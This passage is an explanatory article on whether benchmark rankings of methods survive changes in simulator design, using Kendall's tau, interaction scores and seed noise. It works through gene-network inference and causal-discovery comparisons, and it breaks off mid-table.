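# Testing whether method rankings survive changes in simulator design

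## What does it mean for a ranking of methods to survive a change of simulator?

Researchers often test methods on simulated data, which a program called a simulator, or generator, produces from rules its author chose. Because the author chose the rules, the author knows the correct answer, called the ground truth, and can score each method by how close it comes. A typical study ranks several methods this way. The rules set how many variables there are, what equations link them and how much noise is added, and some of these choices are close to arbitrary. A ranking survives a change of simulator if the methods finish in the same order when these choices change.

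Simulation studies are very common in some fields. Morris, White and Crowther (2017), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, reviewed one volume of *Statistics in Medicine* and found a simulation study in 199 of its 264 research articles. They then closely read a random sample of 100 of those articles. In 97, the data came from a parametric model, and in 69 of those 97, the parameter values were not based on real data.

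### Fields without an answer key

Simulation matters most where real data come with no answer to check against, as in the study of gene regulation. Certain genes, called transcription factors, switch other genes on or off. A gene regulatory network represents these relationships, with genes as nodes and influences as edges. Network inference methods try to recover the edges from measurements of how active each gene is. Bellot, Olsen and colleagues (2015), in *NetBenchmark*, give two reasons why real measurements make a poor test of these methods. Biologists know only part of any real network, so an edge counted as a mistake may be a true one that has not been discovered. Researchers also cannot adjust the noise in real data to see which methods tolerate it.

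Causal discovery, the attempt to work out from data which variables cause which, has the same trouble. Its simulators are structural causal models (SCMs). An SCM consists of a directed graph without loops and, for each variable, a rule that computes it from its parents in the graph and a random disturbance. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArena*, write the rule as

X_j := f_j(parents of X_j, ε_j)

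where f_j is the mechanism and ε_j the noise. In one of their scenarios, outdoor smoke, the infiltration of outside air into the house and a portable filter are among the parents of the indoor particle level. A method receives a table of such values without the graph and has to return the graph.

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, also lacks known correct answers to check its methods against. A network turns each input into lists of numbers called activations, and many researchers suppose that concepts ("features") correspond to directions in the space of those activations. In superposition, a network represents more features than the space has dimensions, so the feature directions overlap and are hard to separate. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. Its encoder picks a few active units for each activation,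 and its decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of those units' learned directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) point out in *SynthSAEBench* that nobody knows the true features of a real language model, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) also relies on synthetic models to compute an SAE's true quality. A simulator used for this purpose, with features planted by its author, is called a testbed.

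Some scientific journals distrust evidence from simulations. *Bioinformatics* asked authors of new methods to include actual biological data, and Sandve and Greiff (2022), in *Access to ground truth at unconstrained size*, objected that the rule could be counterproductive because simulated and experimental data complement each other. *Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking* takes a middle position, noting that a simulation lets the benchmarker plant a known signal but advising the benchmarker to show that summary statistics of the simulated data match those of real data. That advice narrows the range of acceptable simulators but seldom leaves only one, because two programs can agree on every summary checked and still use different equations.

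### What the author of a simulator has to settle

Five decisions recur across these fields. The table sets out how three groups made them.

| Decision | Gene networks (Bellot and colleagues) | Causal discovery (Li and colleagues) | SAE testbed (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Pieces of the *E. coli* and yeast networks, or a random network with a few highly connected genes | 10 families of graph | 16,384 features, 10,880 of them in trees where a child fires only with its parent |
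| Mechanism | Differential equations and enzyme kinetics, according to the simulator | 16 families, from linear to tree-based | Each activation is a weighted sum of the active feature directions |
| Noise | Gaussian, at about 20% of each gene's standard deviation, plus lognormal | 15 families | Chance governs which features fire and how strongly |
| Size | 300 to 2,000 genes | 10 to 100 variables | 768 dimensions |
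| Sample count | About 150 experiments | 1,000 rows | 200 million activations |

Each row is a design factor, a property of the simulator that its author can set. Statisticians call these "factors to vary", and *Tidy simulation* (2025) names sample size and the number of variables as common ones. A simulator variant is one particular setting of all the factors. A sensitivity analysis changes the factors to see which conclusions change.

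Li and colleagues also vary the distributions of the variables that have no parents, the dependence among those variables, and a difficulty setting. If every option could be combined with every other, there would be about six million variants, of which they built 1,000. Most studies try far fewer, and some of the articles that Morris and colleagues reviewed used only one.

### A winner that the second variant reverses

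The following scores are invented. Two methods, A and B, run on two variants of one simulator, and higher is better.

| Invented scores | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Method B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.675 |

A study that used only variant 1 would name A the winner by a wide margin, while one that used only variant 2 would name B. Neither study would be in error, and a reader of one could not guess the result of the other. If the reversal is larger than chance explains, it is a ranking flip.

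Now suppose that A's inventors designed variant 1 and B's inventors designed variant 2. Each paper would report that its own method won. Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022), in *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies*, show that design choices can make a method with no real advantage look superior. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022) describes a direct check called cross-design validation, in which researchers reproduce the evaluations of two published methods, then run each method on the other paper's study design, including its data, competing methods and criteria.

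The overall ranking across both variants depends on how the results are combined. In the table, averaging favours A, 0.70 to 0.65, but the methods tie on wins, with one each, and on mean rank, at 1.5 each. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) compares the mean, the median, the mean rank and the number of times best, and reports no consensus on which one should determine the overall ranking.

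"Survive" needs a fixed definition before anyone measures it. *Benchmarking in cluster analysis* (2018) distinguishes an order that holds on every dataset, an order that holds for every type of data after averaging within the type, and an order that exists only in the aggregate. Requiring the order to hold on every dataset is too strict, since one unlucky draw would break it. An aggregate order is no use here because there is only one, which leaves nothing to compare it with. The sensible choice is to average over repeated runs within each simulator variant and then compare the orders between variants.

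### Kendall's tau

The usual measure of agreement between two orders is Kendall's tau, which the statistician Maurice Kendall introduced in 1938. Take every possible pair of methods. A pair is concordant if both variants put the two methods in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. Two methods may also tie on one variant, which happens often when scores are rounded or the test is small, and the formula then needs a correction. In the version that SciPy, a Python library, computes by default,

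τ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + T)(P + Q + U))

Here P counts the concordant pairs and Q the discordant ones. T counts the pairs that tie on the first variant but not on the second, and U counts those that tie on the second but not on the first. The formula leaves out pairs that tie on both. With no ties, the denominator is the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2 for n methods. The result ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

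In an invented example, three methods score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 on one variant and 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 on another. Two pairs are concordant and the third is tied on the second variant only, so tau with the tie correction is 2/√(2 × 3), or about 0.82. Without the correction, dividing by all three pairs would give 0.67, which penalizes the tie too heavily.

Methods A and B form one pair, and it is discordant, so tau is −1. With two methods and no ties, tau can only be 1 or −1, so it becomes informative only with more methods. *CUDABeaver* (2026), a benchmark of language models that repair code for graphics processors, equates a tau of 0.73 among six models with about two swaps of neighbours, 0.60 with about three and 0.47 with about four. Six models make 15 pairs, and each discordant pair lowers tau by 2/15, or about 0.13.

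Tau treats all swaps alike, but swaps near the top matter more to someone choosing a method. In *CUDABeaver*, the first and last places stayed the same under every protocol, even the one with a tau of 0.47. The more dangerous case is a high tau when the best method has changed. If the top two of ten methods trade places and nothing else moves, tau is still 0.96. Researchers in information retrieval encountered this problem early, because swapping two important documents at the top of a results page matters more than a swap further down. *Weighting by Tying* (2023) reviews versions of tau that penalise swaps at the top more heavily. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, derives one by writing tau in the same form as a cosine similarity between two vectors of scores, which makes it easy to add weights.

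Tau also doesn't account for the size of score differences, so a pair of methods that swaps order by a tiny margin lowers it as much as a pair that swaps by half the scale.

With more than two variants there are many pairs of orders to compare. *Benchmark^2* (2026) averages tau over all of them:

average τ = 2/(K(K − 1)) × the sum of τ over all pairs of the K rankings

Its rankings come from repeated samples of one benchmark's questions, and it counts an average tau above 0.7 as high. The same average can be used for simulator variants, but the threshold does not transfer well. If 19 of 20 variants give the same order and the last reverses it, the average tau over all pairs of variants is 0.8. The ranking would count as highly stable even though the method that ranks first on 19 variants ranks last on the other.

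### How often the top method stays first

A coarser but more practical measure is the share of variants on which the top method stays on top. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) reports this share as top-1 consistency, alongside rank correlations. In the invented example, A is first on one of the two variants, so the share is one half.

How often the leading method keeps first place can change differently from tau, even when both are high. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a test of language models' knowledge, redrew half of the test questions 1,000 times and compared the top-ten order each time with the order on the full set. Tau averaged 0.89, and the leading model kept first place in 94% of the draws.

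The share ignores the order of methods below first place, and a method that loses the lead by 0.001 counts the same as one that collapses. It also depends heavily on the choice of variants. Adding ten slight modifications of variant 1 to the example, with A ahead on each, raises A's share from 1/2 to 11/12 without providing any new information about variant 2. Such additions inflate an average tau in the same way.

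### The interaction score

Neither measure helps to explain a flip. For that, Li and colleagues use an interaction score, which asks how much better a method does on one category of data than its overall strength and the category's overall difficulty predict. With variants as the categories, and F(m,c) as the score of method m on variant c, it is

I(m,c) = F(m,c) − mean of m − mean of c + grand mean

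For A on variant 1 this gives 0.90 − 0.70 − 0.80 + 0.675 = 0.075. For A on variant 2 it is −0.075, and B has the same two values with the signs exchanged. A is a method that suits variant 1, and B suits variant 2, by equal amounts. (In a table of two methods and two variants the four values always have the same size, because each row and each column must sum to zero.)

The connection with flips comes from subtracting B's line from A's. The variant's mean and the grand mean cancel, and what remains is

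gap on variant c = overall gap + I(A,c) − I(B,c)

A leads B by 0.05 overall. On variant 1 the interaction adds 0.15, so A leads by 0.20. On variant 2 it subtracts 0.15, so A trails by 0.10. The ranking reverses on a variant exactly when the interaction favors the trailing method by more than the overall gap. A ranking is therefore most at risk when the leading method's overall lead is small and its advantage depends strongly on the data.

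A large interaction score alone therefore doesn't prove that the ranking flipped. If B's scores were 0.3 lower on both variants, at 0.40 and 0.30, every interaction score would still be 0.075 or −0.075, but A would win on both. A negative score doesn't prove that a method is weak, either. Li and colleagues interpret the negative scores of some otherwise strong methods as a sign that those methods' advantage lies elsewhere.

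Two further cautions apply. All the means depend on which methods and variants are in the table, so adding a method changes everyone's interaction scores. And the subtraction makes sense only if scores on different variants share a scale. Bellot and colleagues found that the range of their accuracy measure differed from one data source to the next, and for the overall comparison they gave up on averaging scores and combined ranks instead. (No method came first on all their sources.)

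### When every score falls

A change of simulator nearly always changes the scores. More noise, for example, makes the problem harder and lowers every method's score. If method A fell from 0.90 to 0.60 and method B from 0.70 to 0.40, both would lose 30 points, but the choice between them would not change, since tau would be 1 and all the interaction scores would be zero. The ranking can also change while average scores barely move. *CUDABeaver* found that the size of the score change was not related to the stability of the ranking across its protocols.

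A uniform drop in scores can still make a ranking less reliable, because scores near the floor crowd together. If variant 2 is so hard that A gets 0.11 and B gets 0.10, the order has survived, but a gap of 0.01 may be smaller than the variation between random seeds.

### Telling a flip from seed noise

Simulators and many methods use random numbers generated from a starting number called the seed. Seed noise is the variation in a score when only the seed changes. Morris and colleagues complain that few reports of simulation studies acknowledge it, and they ask authors to report the Monte Carlo standard error, the uncertainty from running a finite number of repetitions. This uncertainty matters in interpretability research, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report substantial noise between runs in the metrics of SAEBench, a standard SAE benchmark on real language models.

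Two equally strong methods will trade places between two simulator variants half the time by chance alone. If all the methods in a table were equally strong, noise alone would reorder them on every variant.

The first remedy is repetition. Li and colleagues run every SCM five times and average the results. Bellot and colleagues draw ten datasets from each source, test whether the leader's scores differ significantly from those of the other methods, and let methods share first place when they do not. They also make the test stricter to account for the number of comparisons, because 18 methods make 153 pairs. If all the methods were equally good, about eight pairs would still appear different by chance at the usual 5% level.

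A flip then needs a difference larger than the noise on both variants, with opposite signs. Suppose each of the invented scores is the mean of five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds. The standard error of the gap between A and B is then 0.05 × √(2/5), or about 0.03. A's lead of 0.20 on variant 1 is more than six standard errors and B's lead of 0.10 on variant 2 is about three, so this counts as a flip. If the standard deviation were 0.15, the standard error would be about 0.095. A's lead on variant 1 would be borderline, and B's lead on variant 2 would be only about one standard error. In that case, A may have lost its lead on variant 2, but there would not be enough evidence that B overtook it. If B's lead stayed at 0.10, it would take about 18 seeds per method to bring it up to two standard errors.

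Requiring a clear difference on both variants makes false flips rare. For two equal methods with independent noise, a 5% test on each variant produces a false flip about once in 800 tries. But real flips by small margins go undetected unless there are many seeds. A test for interaction is more sensitive because it checks only whether the gap changed between variants (here by 0.30). However, the gap can change without changing the order, as the example with B's scores lowered showed. To address both questions, Pawel, Kook and Reeve planned a regression with a separate term for every method in each of 128 simulated conditions, followed by comparisons between methods within each condition.

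Running both methods on the same simulated datasets also helps, because some datasets are hard for every method and that shared difficulty cancels when one method's score is subtracted from the other's. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), which studies leaderboards where one language model grades the answers of others, uses this pairing to estimate how stable each place is. The procedure redraws the test questions with replacement, scores two neighbours on the leaderboard on the same redrawn set, using a single grading run for each question, and counts how often their order holds. It uses a single run because an ordinary leaderboard grades each question once, and averaging over several would understate that leaderboard's noise. Likewise, a simulation study that will publish one run per method should measure the noise of one run.

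How big a lead a method needs to keep its rank depends on how much a change moves the scores. For two systems whose scores differ by d, *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) gives the probability that one system's shift exceeds the other's by more than d, assuming both shifts are drawn independently from the distribution seen in the data. The scores of closely related methods tend to rise and fall together, so for them the formula overstates the risk of a reversal.

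Seed noise also limits how high a tau we can expect. *BenchBrowser* (2026) measures this limit for a benchmark by ranking the same systems on two separate samples of equal size and computing tau between the two rankings. The equivalent for a simulator is to run one variant twice with different seeds. If that gives a tau of 0.85, then a tau of 0.85 between two different variants is no sign that changing the simulator affected the ranking, but a tau of 0.3 would be.

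## Do rankings of gene-network inference methods survive a change of simulator?

Most comparisons of gene-network inference methods have used a single simulator. Bellot and colleagues counted three earlier reviews and observed that they disagreed about which methods were best. Two of the reviews used the simulator GeneNetWeaver and one used SynTReN. In NetBenchmark, Bellot and colleagues ran ten methods on data from both simulators and from a third, which they call Rogers after its first author.

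### Three ways to simulate a cell

Rogers generates its network as a random graph in which a few genes have many connections and most have few, then solves a system of differential equations until gene activity settles. It simulates only knockout experiments, in which the experimenter silences one gene and records how the others respond.

In *SynTReN*, Van den Bulcke, Van Leemput and colleagues (2006) argued that most random-graph models match real regulatory networks on one property at a time but not on several together. Their program therefore cuts connected pieces out of the known networks of *E. coli* and yeast. It then computes each gene's activity from its regulators with equations from enzyme kinetics. To limit computation on large networks, it solves the equations one gene at a time, assuming each gene's activity has already reached a steady level. It imitates changing conditions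 by giving a few input genes random values.

GeneNetWeaver also cuts pieces from known networks, but it solves a full system of nonlinear differential equations. It supplied the simulated data for three rounds of the DREAM challenges, a series of open competitions in network inference. According to SourceForge's *GeneNetWeaver* page, it can simulate knockouts, partial knockdowns, time series and "multifactorial" experiments, in which genes shift by small random amounts. Bellot and colleagues used multifactorial data from both SynTReN and GeneNetWeaver because biologists collect that kind most often, although it carries less information than a full set of knockouts.

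The three simulators therefore differ in network, equations and type of experiment. The researchers used them to build five large pools of noise-free experiments, one from Rogers and two each from SynTReN and GeneNetWeaver. They then made ten datasets from each pool, drawing about 150 experiments at random for each dataset and adding noise.

### The scores

Every method returns a list of gene pairs ordered by confidence that one gene regulates the other. As pairs are accepted from the top of the list, precision is the fraction of accepted pairs that are real edges, and recall is the fraction of all real edges found. The score is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Bellot and colleagues stopped at the top 20% of possible connections, reasoning that biologists care most about the confident predictions, and ignored the direction of each edge. A random guess scores 0.001 or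 less.

| Method | What it measures | Rogers | SynTReN, *E. coli*, 300 genes | SynTReN, *E. coli*, 1,000 genes | GeneNetWeaver, *E. coli* | GeneNetWeaver, yeast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCIT | Partial correlation | 0.177 | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.063 | 0.044 |
| GeneNet | Partial correlation | 0.140 | 0.062 | 0.013 | 0.085 | 0.037 |
| Z-score | Response to a presumed knockout | 0.140 | 0.028 | 0.003 | 0.001 | <0.001 |
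| MutRank | Ranked correlation | 0.042 | 0.063 | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| Genie3 | Prediction by random forests | 0.024 | 0.134 | 0.036 | 0.108 | 0.069 |
| CLR | Mutual information | 0.005 | 0.139 | 0.042 | 0.139 | 0.106 |
| MRNET | Mutual information | 0.005 | 0.109 | 0.021 | 0.134 | 0.126 |
| MRNETB | Mutual information | 0.005 | 0.118 | 0.021 | 0.084 | 0.058 |
| ARACNE | Mutual information | 0.004 | 0.039 | 0.006 | 0.106 | 0.101 |
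| C3NET | Mutual information | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.006 | 0.100 | 0.095 |

Partial correlation is the correlation between two genes after removing the influence of other genes. Mutual information measures how much knowing one gene's level reduces uncertainty about another's, whatever the shape of the relationship.

PCIT comes first on Rogers and eighth of ten on GeneNetWeaver's *E. coli* network. CLR, first on that network, shares sixth place on Rogers with a score about one thirty-fifth of PCIT's. Chance in the draw of experiments and noise cannot account for the reversal. Using the standard deviations across the ten datasets, PCIT leads CLR on Rogers by more than 30 standard errors and trails it on the *E. coli* network by nearly 30. (Those errors do not cover the draw of the network itself, since all ten Rogers datasets share one random graph.)

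### Working out tau

Kendall's tau measures the overall disagreement between the two rankings. The table below lists the methods in their order on Rogers. For each method, it gives the number of lower-ranked methods that stay below it on GeneNetWeaver's *E. coli* network (concordant pairs) and the number that overtake it (discordant pairs).

| Method | Methods it beats on Rogers | Of these, beaten on GeneNetWeaver too | Of these, ahead on GeneNetWeaver |
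|---|---|---|---|
| PCIT | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| GeneNet | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Z-score | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| MutRank | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Genie3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| CLR | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| MRNET | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| MRNETB | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| ARACNE | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 12 | 29 |

Ten methods make 45 pairs. The four missing from the total are ties on Rogers, one between GeneNet and the Z-score and three among CLR, MRNET and MRNETB. With the correction for ties,

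τ = (12 − 29) / √(45 × 41) = −17 / 42.95 ≈ −0.40

Dividing by all 45 pairs instead gives −0.38. Either way, the reversed Rogers ranking would predict the order of two methods on GeneNetWeaver better than the original.

The two GeneNetWeaver sources agree much better. Between *E. coli* and yeast, 40 pairs of methods are concordant and 5 are discordant, so tau is 35/45, or 0.78. One of the discordant pairs is the top two methods, with CLR ahead on *E. coli* and MRNET ahead on yeast. CLR's lead on *E. coli* is 0.005, little more than one standard error, and Bellot and colleagues let the two share first place. MRNET leads on yeast by about six standard errors, so the change of source breaks a tie rather than reversing a clear ranking.

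The same calculation gives 0.95 for the two SynTReN sources, with no discordant pairs of methods. SynTReN against GeneNetWeaver gives between 0.26 and 0.42, and Rogers against any of the other four sources gives between −0.10 and −0.49. Keeping the simulator and changing the organism from *E. coli* to yeast changed the ranking less than keeping *E. coli* and changing the simulator. The average over all ten pairs of sources is 0.20, which is not typical of any of these groups.

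### Why PCIT and the Z-score lead on Rogers

Bellot and colleagues write that PCIT and the Z-score succeed on Rogers because both methods assume knockout experiments and normally distributed samples, and Rogers produces its data that way.

The Z-score shows how literal such a match can be. If experiment k silenced gene i, the method's score for an edge from i to another gene j is

z_ij = |x_jk − μ_j| / σ_j

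where x_jk is the level of j in that experiment, and μ_j and σ_j are the mean and standard deviation of j over all experiments. A gene that moves far from its usual level when i is silenced is probably a target of i. The method has to know which gene the experimenter silenced, and if nobody supplies that information, it takes the gene with the lowest reading. On knockout data this is a sensible guess. On multifactorial data no gene is silenced, the lowest reading belongs to a more or less arbitrary gene, and the method scores 0.001 on GeneNetWeaver's *E. coli* network.

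The Z-score's results on Rogers are roughly proportional to the share of genes silenced. The Rogers pool has 1,000 genes and 1,000 experiments, which suggests one knockout per gene. The Z-score gets 0.018 with 20 experiments, 0.046 with 50, 0.179 with 200 and 0.726 with 800. If so, each score is about nine-tenths of the share of genes silenced, as one would expect from a method that finds nearly all the targets of a silenced gene and nothing else.

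The explanation fits PCIT less well. PCIT works from correlations and has no step that detects knockouts, so only the assumption about normal distributions clearly applies to it. But the pattern in the table extends beyond two methods. On Rogers, the top four methods are the Z-score and the three built on correlation, while the five built on mutual information take the last five places. On GeneNetWeaver's *E. coli* network those five finish first, second, fourth, fifth and seventh. A likely reason is that a gene has one extreme reading when one experiment in 150 silences its regulator. That reading can change a correlation coefficient a lot but barely affects an estimate of mutual information.

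### Noise and sample count

The top-ranked method can also change when the simulator stays the same. Bellot and colleagues varied the Gaussian noise from none to 100% of each gene's standard deviation. On Rogers, PCIT led up to 50% noise. The Z-score led by only 0.001 at 75% noise, but clearly at 100%, by 0.125 to 0.097. GeneNet fell from 0.140 without noise to 0.006.

On all four SynTReN and GeneNetWeaver sources, MRNET was best without noise and CLR was best at 50% noise and above. On the *E. coli* network from GeneNetWeaver, ARACNE fell from third place to seventh as noise increased, and PCIT rose from eighth to fourth. Tau between the noise-free and noisiest rankings on that network is 0.42, no higher than the best agreement between SynTReN and GeneNetWeaver. Bellot and colleagues describe most of the methods as quite robust to noise, but they are referring to the scores, and the rankings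 were less robust.

Sample count had an even stronger effect. On the same network, the top-scoring method was PCIT with 20 experiments, CLR with 50, MRNET with 200 (narrowly ahead of CLR) and ARACNE with 800. PCIT was eighth with 800. Bellot and colleagues note that ARACNE and C3NET suffer most when experiments are few, because both discard edges by comparing estimates of mutual information, which are then unreliable. Benchmarks with 150 and 800 experiments would therefore lead to different recommendations, each right for a laboratory with that much data.

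### The review that put the Z-score first

*Supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised inference of gene regulatory networks* (Maetschke, Madhamshettiwar and colleagues, 2013) compared 17 methods that don't learn from known edges and ranked the Z-score and plain Pearson correlation as the two best. NetBenchmark, published two years later, ranks the Z-score last on four of its five sources.

Bellot and colleagues offer several reasons for the disagreement. The earlier review scored all the connections a method returned, while they scored only the confident ones. It also used a different measure, the area under the curve of true positives against false positives, which may favor methods that return few connections, and its data came from GeneNetWeaver's knockout and knockdown experiments. When Bellot and colleagues ran their methods under the earlier review's conditions, the Z-score was again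 among the best on knockout data.

So the two studies agree when the type of experiment is the same. Maetschke and colleagues also tested multifactorial data, where the Z-score lost its place to correlation methods. On knockout data from GeneNetWeaver, the Z-score scored about 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and no other method in the group did well. Since the Z-score does well when GeneNetWeaver simulates knockouts, its Rogers flip came from the type of experiment, not from the Rogers equations or the invented network.

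Another result in the review supports the explanation from extreme readings. Spearman and Kendall correlation did well on multifactorial data but poorly on knockouts. They replace each reading with its rank, which removes the extreme values that make a knockout visible. Pearson correlation, which uses the readings themselves, came second on every type of data.

Maetschke and colleagues acknowledged that the rest of their ranking meant little. Most differences between methods were statistically significant but small, and the order changed with the type of experiment, the source network and the network size. For example, a method based on simple distances between profiles was their best for ten-gene networks on multifactorial data, but not on average over all sizes.

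### Later simulators

Seçilmiş, Hillerton and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge of the perturbation design is essential*, compared ten methods on GeneNetWeaver and on GeneSPIDER, a simulator that three of them had helped to build. They gave half the methods the perturbation design, a table recording which gene each experiment had knocked down. The other half saw only the gene readings. Each simulator supplied five networks of 100 genes at three noise levels, with three repeats of every knockdown. (A second set of tests used 250 genes.)

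Every method that used the design beat every method that did not, on both simulators and at every noise level. When the researchers shuffled the design so that it named the wrong genes, those methods did no better than guessing. This is the most robust ranking in the gene-network literature discussed here, but it only separates two groups, and the order within the better group was not stable. The Z-score was the most accurate method on both simulators when noise was high. At medium and low noise on GeneSPIDER, the other design-based methods overtook it, and Seçilmiş and colleagues remark that it can be either the best or the worst of its group.

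GeneSPIDER generates its data from a linear approximation, which matches the assumption of the least-squares method in the comparison that gene readings and perturbations obey a linear equation once the cell settles. Some design-based methods reached a perfect score on GeneSPIDER at low noise. *GeneSNAKE* (Hillerton, Björk and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer simulator from the same laboratory that removes this match by simulating messenger RNA and protein separately, with nonlinear responses. On this simulator, accuracy stays short of perfect even with no noise. Hillerton, Björk and colleagues attribute the shortfall to testing mostly linear methods on a nonlinear simulator, and to networks that are harder to recover because they are rich in feed-forward loops, where one gene regulates a second and both regulate a third.

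The loops matter for rankings as well as for scores. Hillerton and colleagues point to the fifth DREAM challenge, in which regression methods struggled with loops and methods based on information theory recovered them better. A simulator whose networks contain too few loops would therefore make regression methods look better than they are. Hillerton and colleagues warn that unrealistic networks could make comparisons between methods invalid. They also acknowledge that if the networks are so hard that every method fails, the comparison can't show which method is better.

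GeneSNAKE reproduced one part of the earlier result, that Genie3, which ignores the design, trails methods that use it. This ranking has now held in three simulators. But all three runs used single-gene perturbations with a known design, the only kind of data the winning methods can handle, so the agreement is no guide for a laboratory with multifactorial data.

Papers that introduce new methods tend to reuse these settings. *BiGSM* (2025), which presents a Bayesian inference method, uses GeneSPIDER with the same three signal-to-noise ratios and average of three links per gene. It also uses a web server that includes GeneNetWeaver data.

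Single-cell data raise a different problem, because a simulator should reproduce the paths that cells in a developing tissue follow from one type to another. Pratapa, Jalihal and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking algorithms for gene regulatory network inference from single-cell transcriptomic data*, built a test suite called BEELINE from synthetic networks, published Boolean models of real regulatory systems, and experimental data. GeneNetWeaver produced no recognizable paths from their six synthetic networks, so they wrote a new simulator, BoolODE, that turns a logical rule for each gene into differential equations. Methods recovered the synthetic networks better than they recovered the Boolean models. The methods whose top predictions were most precise on the Boolean models also did well on the experimental data, which is some evidence that the ranking carries over.

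Even in BEELINE, a small setting can change a result. *Dynamic gene regulatory network inference from single-cell data using optimal transport* (2025) tested its method with the simulated cells divided into 8 or 15 time points. The choice made little difference except on one network, a chain of 18 genes that switch on in rapid succession, which 8 time points were too few to follow.

How the data are prepared can also change the ranking of methods. Single-cell measurements contain many false zeros, which imputation methods try to fill in. Lasri, Shahrezaei and Sturrock (2022), in *Benchmarking imputation methods for network inference*, varied the network shape, the density of links and how regulators combine within one simulator, and found that the best imputation method depended on the inference method used after it.

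### What CLR's average rank hides

Bellot and colleagues found no overall winner among ten methods, but they recommend CLR as a good general choice because it was the best on most of their datasets, held up under noise, and needed little computing time. On the GeneNetWeaver *E. coli* source it took about one second of computing time, against 47 minutes for Genie3. Averaging each method's rank over the five sources in the table supports their recommendation. CLR's mean rank is 2.4, followed by Genie3 at 3.4 and MRNET at 3.6, with PCIT at 6.0 and the Z-score last at 8.5.

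That average depends on the mix of sources. Four of the five came from simulators that took subnetworks from known networks and ran multifactorial experiments, and only one, Rogers, came from knockouts. If there had been four Rogers sources, each ordering the methods as the existing one does, Genie3 would have had the best mean rank despite being first on none of the sources, and CLR and PCIT would have tied just behind it. Nobody chose the mix to reflect how often biologists do each kind of experiment.

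Ranks also don't show how far apart the scores are. CLR ranked sixth on Rogers, but it scored 0.005 against the winner's 0.177. For a biologist with knockout data, that is the difference between a nearly useless list and a partly correct one. The Z-score has a mean rank of 8.5, but it nearly ties for second place when its assumption holds and does little better than guessing when the assumption fails. Bellot and colleagues recognize this, and for complete knockout data they recommend the Z-score, followed by PCIT and GeneNet.

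CLR did not keep its ranking in the comparison on GeneNetWeaver and GeneSPIDER, where it was one of the two least accurate methods on every dataset. Part of the drop is due to scoring, because Seçilmiş and colleagues counted the direction of each edge, which CLR does not infer. They dismiss much of NetBenchmark because it ignores direction and because its accuracies are low enough to limit its use. The rest of the drop probably comes from the data, since the single-gene knockdowns resemble the Rogers knockouts on which CLR had already failed.

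## Do rankings of causal discovery methods survive a change of generator?

Causal discovery has had a broader test than gene-network inference. Li and colleagues ran 18 methods on 1,200 SCMs of three kinds under one protocol. The same method had the highest F1 score, their main measure of accuracy, on all three kinds, and the same four methods always ranked in the top four. The order of the other 14 changed a great deal, and the leading method was no longer first on real data.

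### Three families of SCM and 18 methods

The synthetic family is the 1,000 SCMs from the first section. The semantic family contains 100 SCMs of practical processes, such as the smoke scenario, with 17 to 25 named variables each. The formula family contains 100 SCMs built around scientific equations, such as the one that converts a barometer reading to sea-level pressure, with 16 to 25 variables each. The equations hold exactly, so the only randomness is in the inputs and the measuring instruments. Language models helped draft and review the semantic and formula SCMs, starting from topics that people chose.

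In the first test, every row of each table came from the undisturbed SCM. In the second, 200 of the 1,000 rows came from interventions, in which the simulator sets a variable to a new value and recomputes every variable downstream of it. Only seven of the methods ran on the second test, so the scores below come from the first unless stated otherwise.

PC, CDIS and IGSP infer the graph largely by testing which variables are independent of each other given the values of others. GIES adds and removes edges to improve a statistical score. LiNGAM and DAS assume a particular form for the rules relating the variables or for the noise. NOTEARS, NOTEARS-MLP, DAGMA and SDCD represent the graph as a matrix and adjust it by gradient descent, with a penalty that discourages loops. Seven pretrained methods are neural networks trained on large collections of simulated tables with known graphs, and they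 predict the graph of a new table directly. RandomRegress is a control that puts the variables in random order and regresses each one on those before it.

### F1 and structural Hamming distance

F1 combines precision and recall, the two quantities behind the gene-network scores, into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An edge counts as correct only if it points the right way. Structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of missing, extra and reversed edges in the returned graph, so lower is better.

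F1 and SHD can rank two methods differently. Suppose the true graph has 33 edges. One method returns 10 edges, of which 8 are correct, so its F1 is 0.37 and its SHD is 27 (25 missing edges and 2 extra). Another returns 50 edges, of which 22 are correct. Its F1 is better, at 0.53, but its SHD is worse, at 39.

| Method | Type | F1, synthetic | F1, semantic | F1, formula | SHD, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
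| FoundCause | Pretrained | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 33.4 |
| TabCausal | Pretrained | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 29.5 |
| GIES | Search | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 36.7 |
| CDFM | Pretrained | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 45.8 |
| CauScale | Pretrained | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 65.9 |
| IGSP | Search | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 43.3 |
| SEA | Pretrained | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 52.8 |
| CDIS | Search | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 31.0 |
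| SDCD | Gradient descent | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 61.5 |
| NOTEARS-MLP | Gradient descent | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 44.1 |
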